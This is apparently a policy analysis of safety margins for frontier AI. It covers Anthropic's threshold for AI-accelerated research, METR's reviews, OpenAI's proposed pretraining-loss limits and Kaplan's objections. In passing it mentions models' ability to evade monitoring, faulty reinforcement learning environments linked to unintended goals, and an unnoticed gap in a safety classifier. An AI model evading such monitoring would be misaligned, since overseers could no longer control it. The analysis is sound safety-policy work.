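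Developers therefore need to test each dangerous ability directly and give it its own margin. When every model scores zero, partial solutions of the kind van Adrichem and colleagues used might show which models are getting close, although those experiments covered mostly school and competition mathematics. Good forecasts of general benchmarks cannot replace these tests. The AI Digest's respondents forecast such benchmarks well but did not expect OpenAI to raise its biological and chemical risk rating.

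### A threshold for the pace of progress

As of July 2026, Anthropic's policy also had a threshold for how fast AI improves. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes it as concerning AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessments, explains the worry as a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development and capabilities then rise in large, destabilising steps. Such a doubling would also make a nine-point margin too small.

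METR had asked for better early evidence before the issue became urgent. In its review of the February Risk Report, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate the work completely, a stage that a threshold only for full automation would miss.

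According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic stated in the August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less definite in the private version it gave METR. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

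No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from 2. METR later estimated Anthropic's growth at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so there is a roughly even chance that the true ratio is above two. A policy with a threshold of two has to specify whether the company must act once the best estimate reaches two, or as soon as it cannot rule two out. With errors this large, that choice can matter more than the exact threshold.

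The overall pace also differs slightly from what the threshold concerns, which is the speedup due to AI. If progress has become twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Someone could therefore agree that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled and still deny that AI had doubled it. The size of the safety margin depends on the slope whatever its cause, but the cause matters for predicting whether the slope will rise again.

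In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

By then the 15 July cut-off was 113 days old. Anthropic had published its report on 14 August, 30 days after the cut-off, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) commented that such a gap would have been fine a year earlier but now seemed long. dprkay reads a recent slope of about 29 points a year from METR's graph of Anthropic's models. At that pace, the models would have improved by 9 points on Anthropic's version of the index between the cut-off and METR's review, equal to the entire margin in the first calculation. Outside review of this kind can correct a policy, but it is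 too slow to rely on for warnings.

A company's employees can also start using a model well before its public release date. According to Brinsa, METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them. A model that helps with research can affect the pace of progress from that day, even if it is never released. A safety margin for risks inside the company should therefore start from the date of internal access and include the time needed to test, report and respond.

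Anthropic's position changed within weeks. It had warned in its IPO prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had not observed the doubling in current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states that Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

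Acting on expected progress saves time. If the slope doubles, the index rises by about 8 points in the three and a half months it usually takes to detect the change. A developer that waits for proof could use up almost all of the nine-point margin before it begins to respond. But people outside Anthropic cannot check the forecast, because the company redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment. Under the same arrangement, a less cautious company could forecast slow progress and postpone its safeguards.

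### A common limit on pretraining loss

A developer could instead control how fast its models improve. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that tracking how well models predict text is the key to understanding advances in AI. Pachocki suggested common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring a model through its written reasoning.

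GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he admits he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

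The slope determines how much time that leaves. At the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated for the period since February 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months and reach 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken about three years. A safety team that had planned around the earlier rate would have to do the same work in less than a fifth of the time.

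Loss has an advantage as a basis for limits because its residuals are small. Marin forecast the final loss of its largest model to within 0.2% before training it. At a loss of 0.70, an error of 0.2% is 0.0014, or about three days of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. A developer that keeps to a tested recipe can therefore know before a run starts whether the model will cross the limit. Limits on raw compute are just as easy to apply in advance, but they don't account for improvements in efficiency. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a much better measure for this reason, but who isn't sure it is the right one.

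Loss per token can be misleading when comparing developers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900 nats. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second would seem to have entered Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this problem if all developers use the same text.

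Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out:

- Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning.
- Developers could evade the limit at almost no cost, by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model.
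- A limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of giving models unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Because of the first drawback, a limit on loss could block a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

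Besides loss, Kaplan would therefore track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### What could rise while loss stays within its limit

The best direct evidence comes from openly available models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the ECI of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 from each one's release date and the loss of its base model. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. So even a limit on loss that stopped base models from improving would have only about halved the pace of progress. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material.

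With a slope of 6.9, a five-month period and the same 3-point allowance, the margin formula gives 5.9 points, compared with 8.8 without the limit. The reduction is useful, but it assumes that developers would not change their work in response to the limit. If they moved researchers and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the slope at fixed loss would probably rise. Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to the leading closed models under a limit, and 19 models are too few to settle the question.

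Kaplan's extra measures cover some of the gaps, but not all of them, and some would give their warning only after training.

| Source of a sudden gain | Effect on pretraining loss | Effect on an index of finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Falls, and developers can often predict by how much | Rises, but only after training |
| More reinforcement learning | None | Rises, but only after training |
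| Better tools or more computation per task | None | Rises only if someone retests the model |
| One narrow dangerous ability | Little or none | Little or none |

A separate test of how well models evade monitoring would help measure one such narrow ability. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research might show a change of slope, but they are much too uncertain to support a precise limit. Detecting a jump in, say, the ability to help make a biological weapon would still require a test of that ability, because none of these measures would reliably reveal it.

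In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a loss limit despite similar doubts. As an extreme example of how a developer could evade it, they describe a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinitely bad loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice crude tricks like this, but unusual training methods could make it unclear what counts as cheating. They also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

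Their other main worry is that unused improvements would build up under a limit. Suppose developers hold loss at 0.76 for a year while their researchers keep finding better methods at the recent pace. When the limit ends, they could train a model with a loss of about 0.60. That would skip the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities, and nobody would have tested a model inside it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better pretraining methods. Lowering the limit in small steps, with tests after each, would reduce the danger too, even if researchers had already found the methods for the later steps. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit on its own, because it would gain time and developers could improve the standard later.

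### Forecasts, measured results or a fixed margin

Acting on measured results is the easiest approach to defend, because outsiders can often check the results and the developer is less likely to delay a harmless model. But measured results come late, and some tests stop working just when they become important, as METR's time-horizon tasks did with Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic had less confidence in its rating of the risk from automated research because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. A saturated test shows only that ability is above some level, so the developer can no longer tell an expected gain from a surprise.

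Forecasts can trigger action before a dangerous model exists, but forecasters have a poor record. Expert forecasts for 2026 were often far too low, while the AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. A company that forecasts its own progress also has a financial interest in what it predicts.

A fixed margin needs no judgement when the decision is made, and anyone can check whether a score has crossed the line. It fails when the slope changes, as the margin from mid-2024 would have done. Planners can address this by calculating the margin from a pessimistic slope and recalculating it on set dates. The three approaches can also be combined if the margin sets the latest date for action. New measurements or a credible forecast of faster progress could then bring that date forward, but a forecast of slow progress could not postpone it.

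How large the margin should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the chance that waiting would leave safeguards too late, F the cost of an unnecessary early response, and L the cost of a late one. Acting early is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + L)

If a late response does 30 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act once p exceeds about 3%. A 3-point margin has about that chance of failing when the slope is right. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the slope has doubled, the risk of failure rises to 12%, which justifies the 12-point margin at the same ratio of harms.

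In ordinary times, the larger margin means about three extra months of caution. If scores rise 14 points a year and a response takes five months, safeguards would be ready about two and a half months early with a 9-point margin and five and a half months early with a 12-point margin. During that time, users may have to wait for a useful model or put up with restrictions it does not yet need. Repeated false alarms could also make staff and governments less willing to act on a real one.

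The harm from acting late is harder to estimate and sometimes permanent. A developer can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that others have downloaded or stolen. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the coverage of a classifier that screens for dangerous requests. The response time in the margin formula should therefore run until someone has checked that the safeguards work.

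Competition makes false alarms more damaging to a single company, because a company that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not pursue self-improving AI. A common limit would reduce this damage, because no participating company would lose ground to another. Companies could then reasonably act at a lower probability of danger, and so with a larger margin, than any one of them would choose alone.
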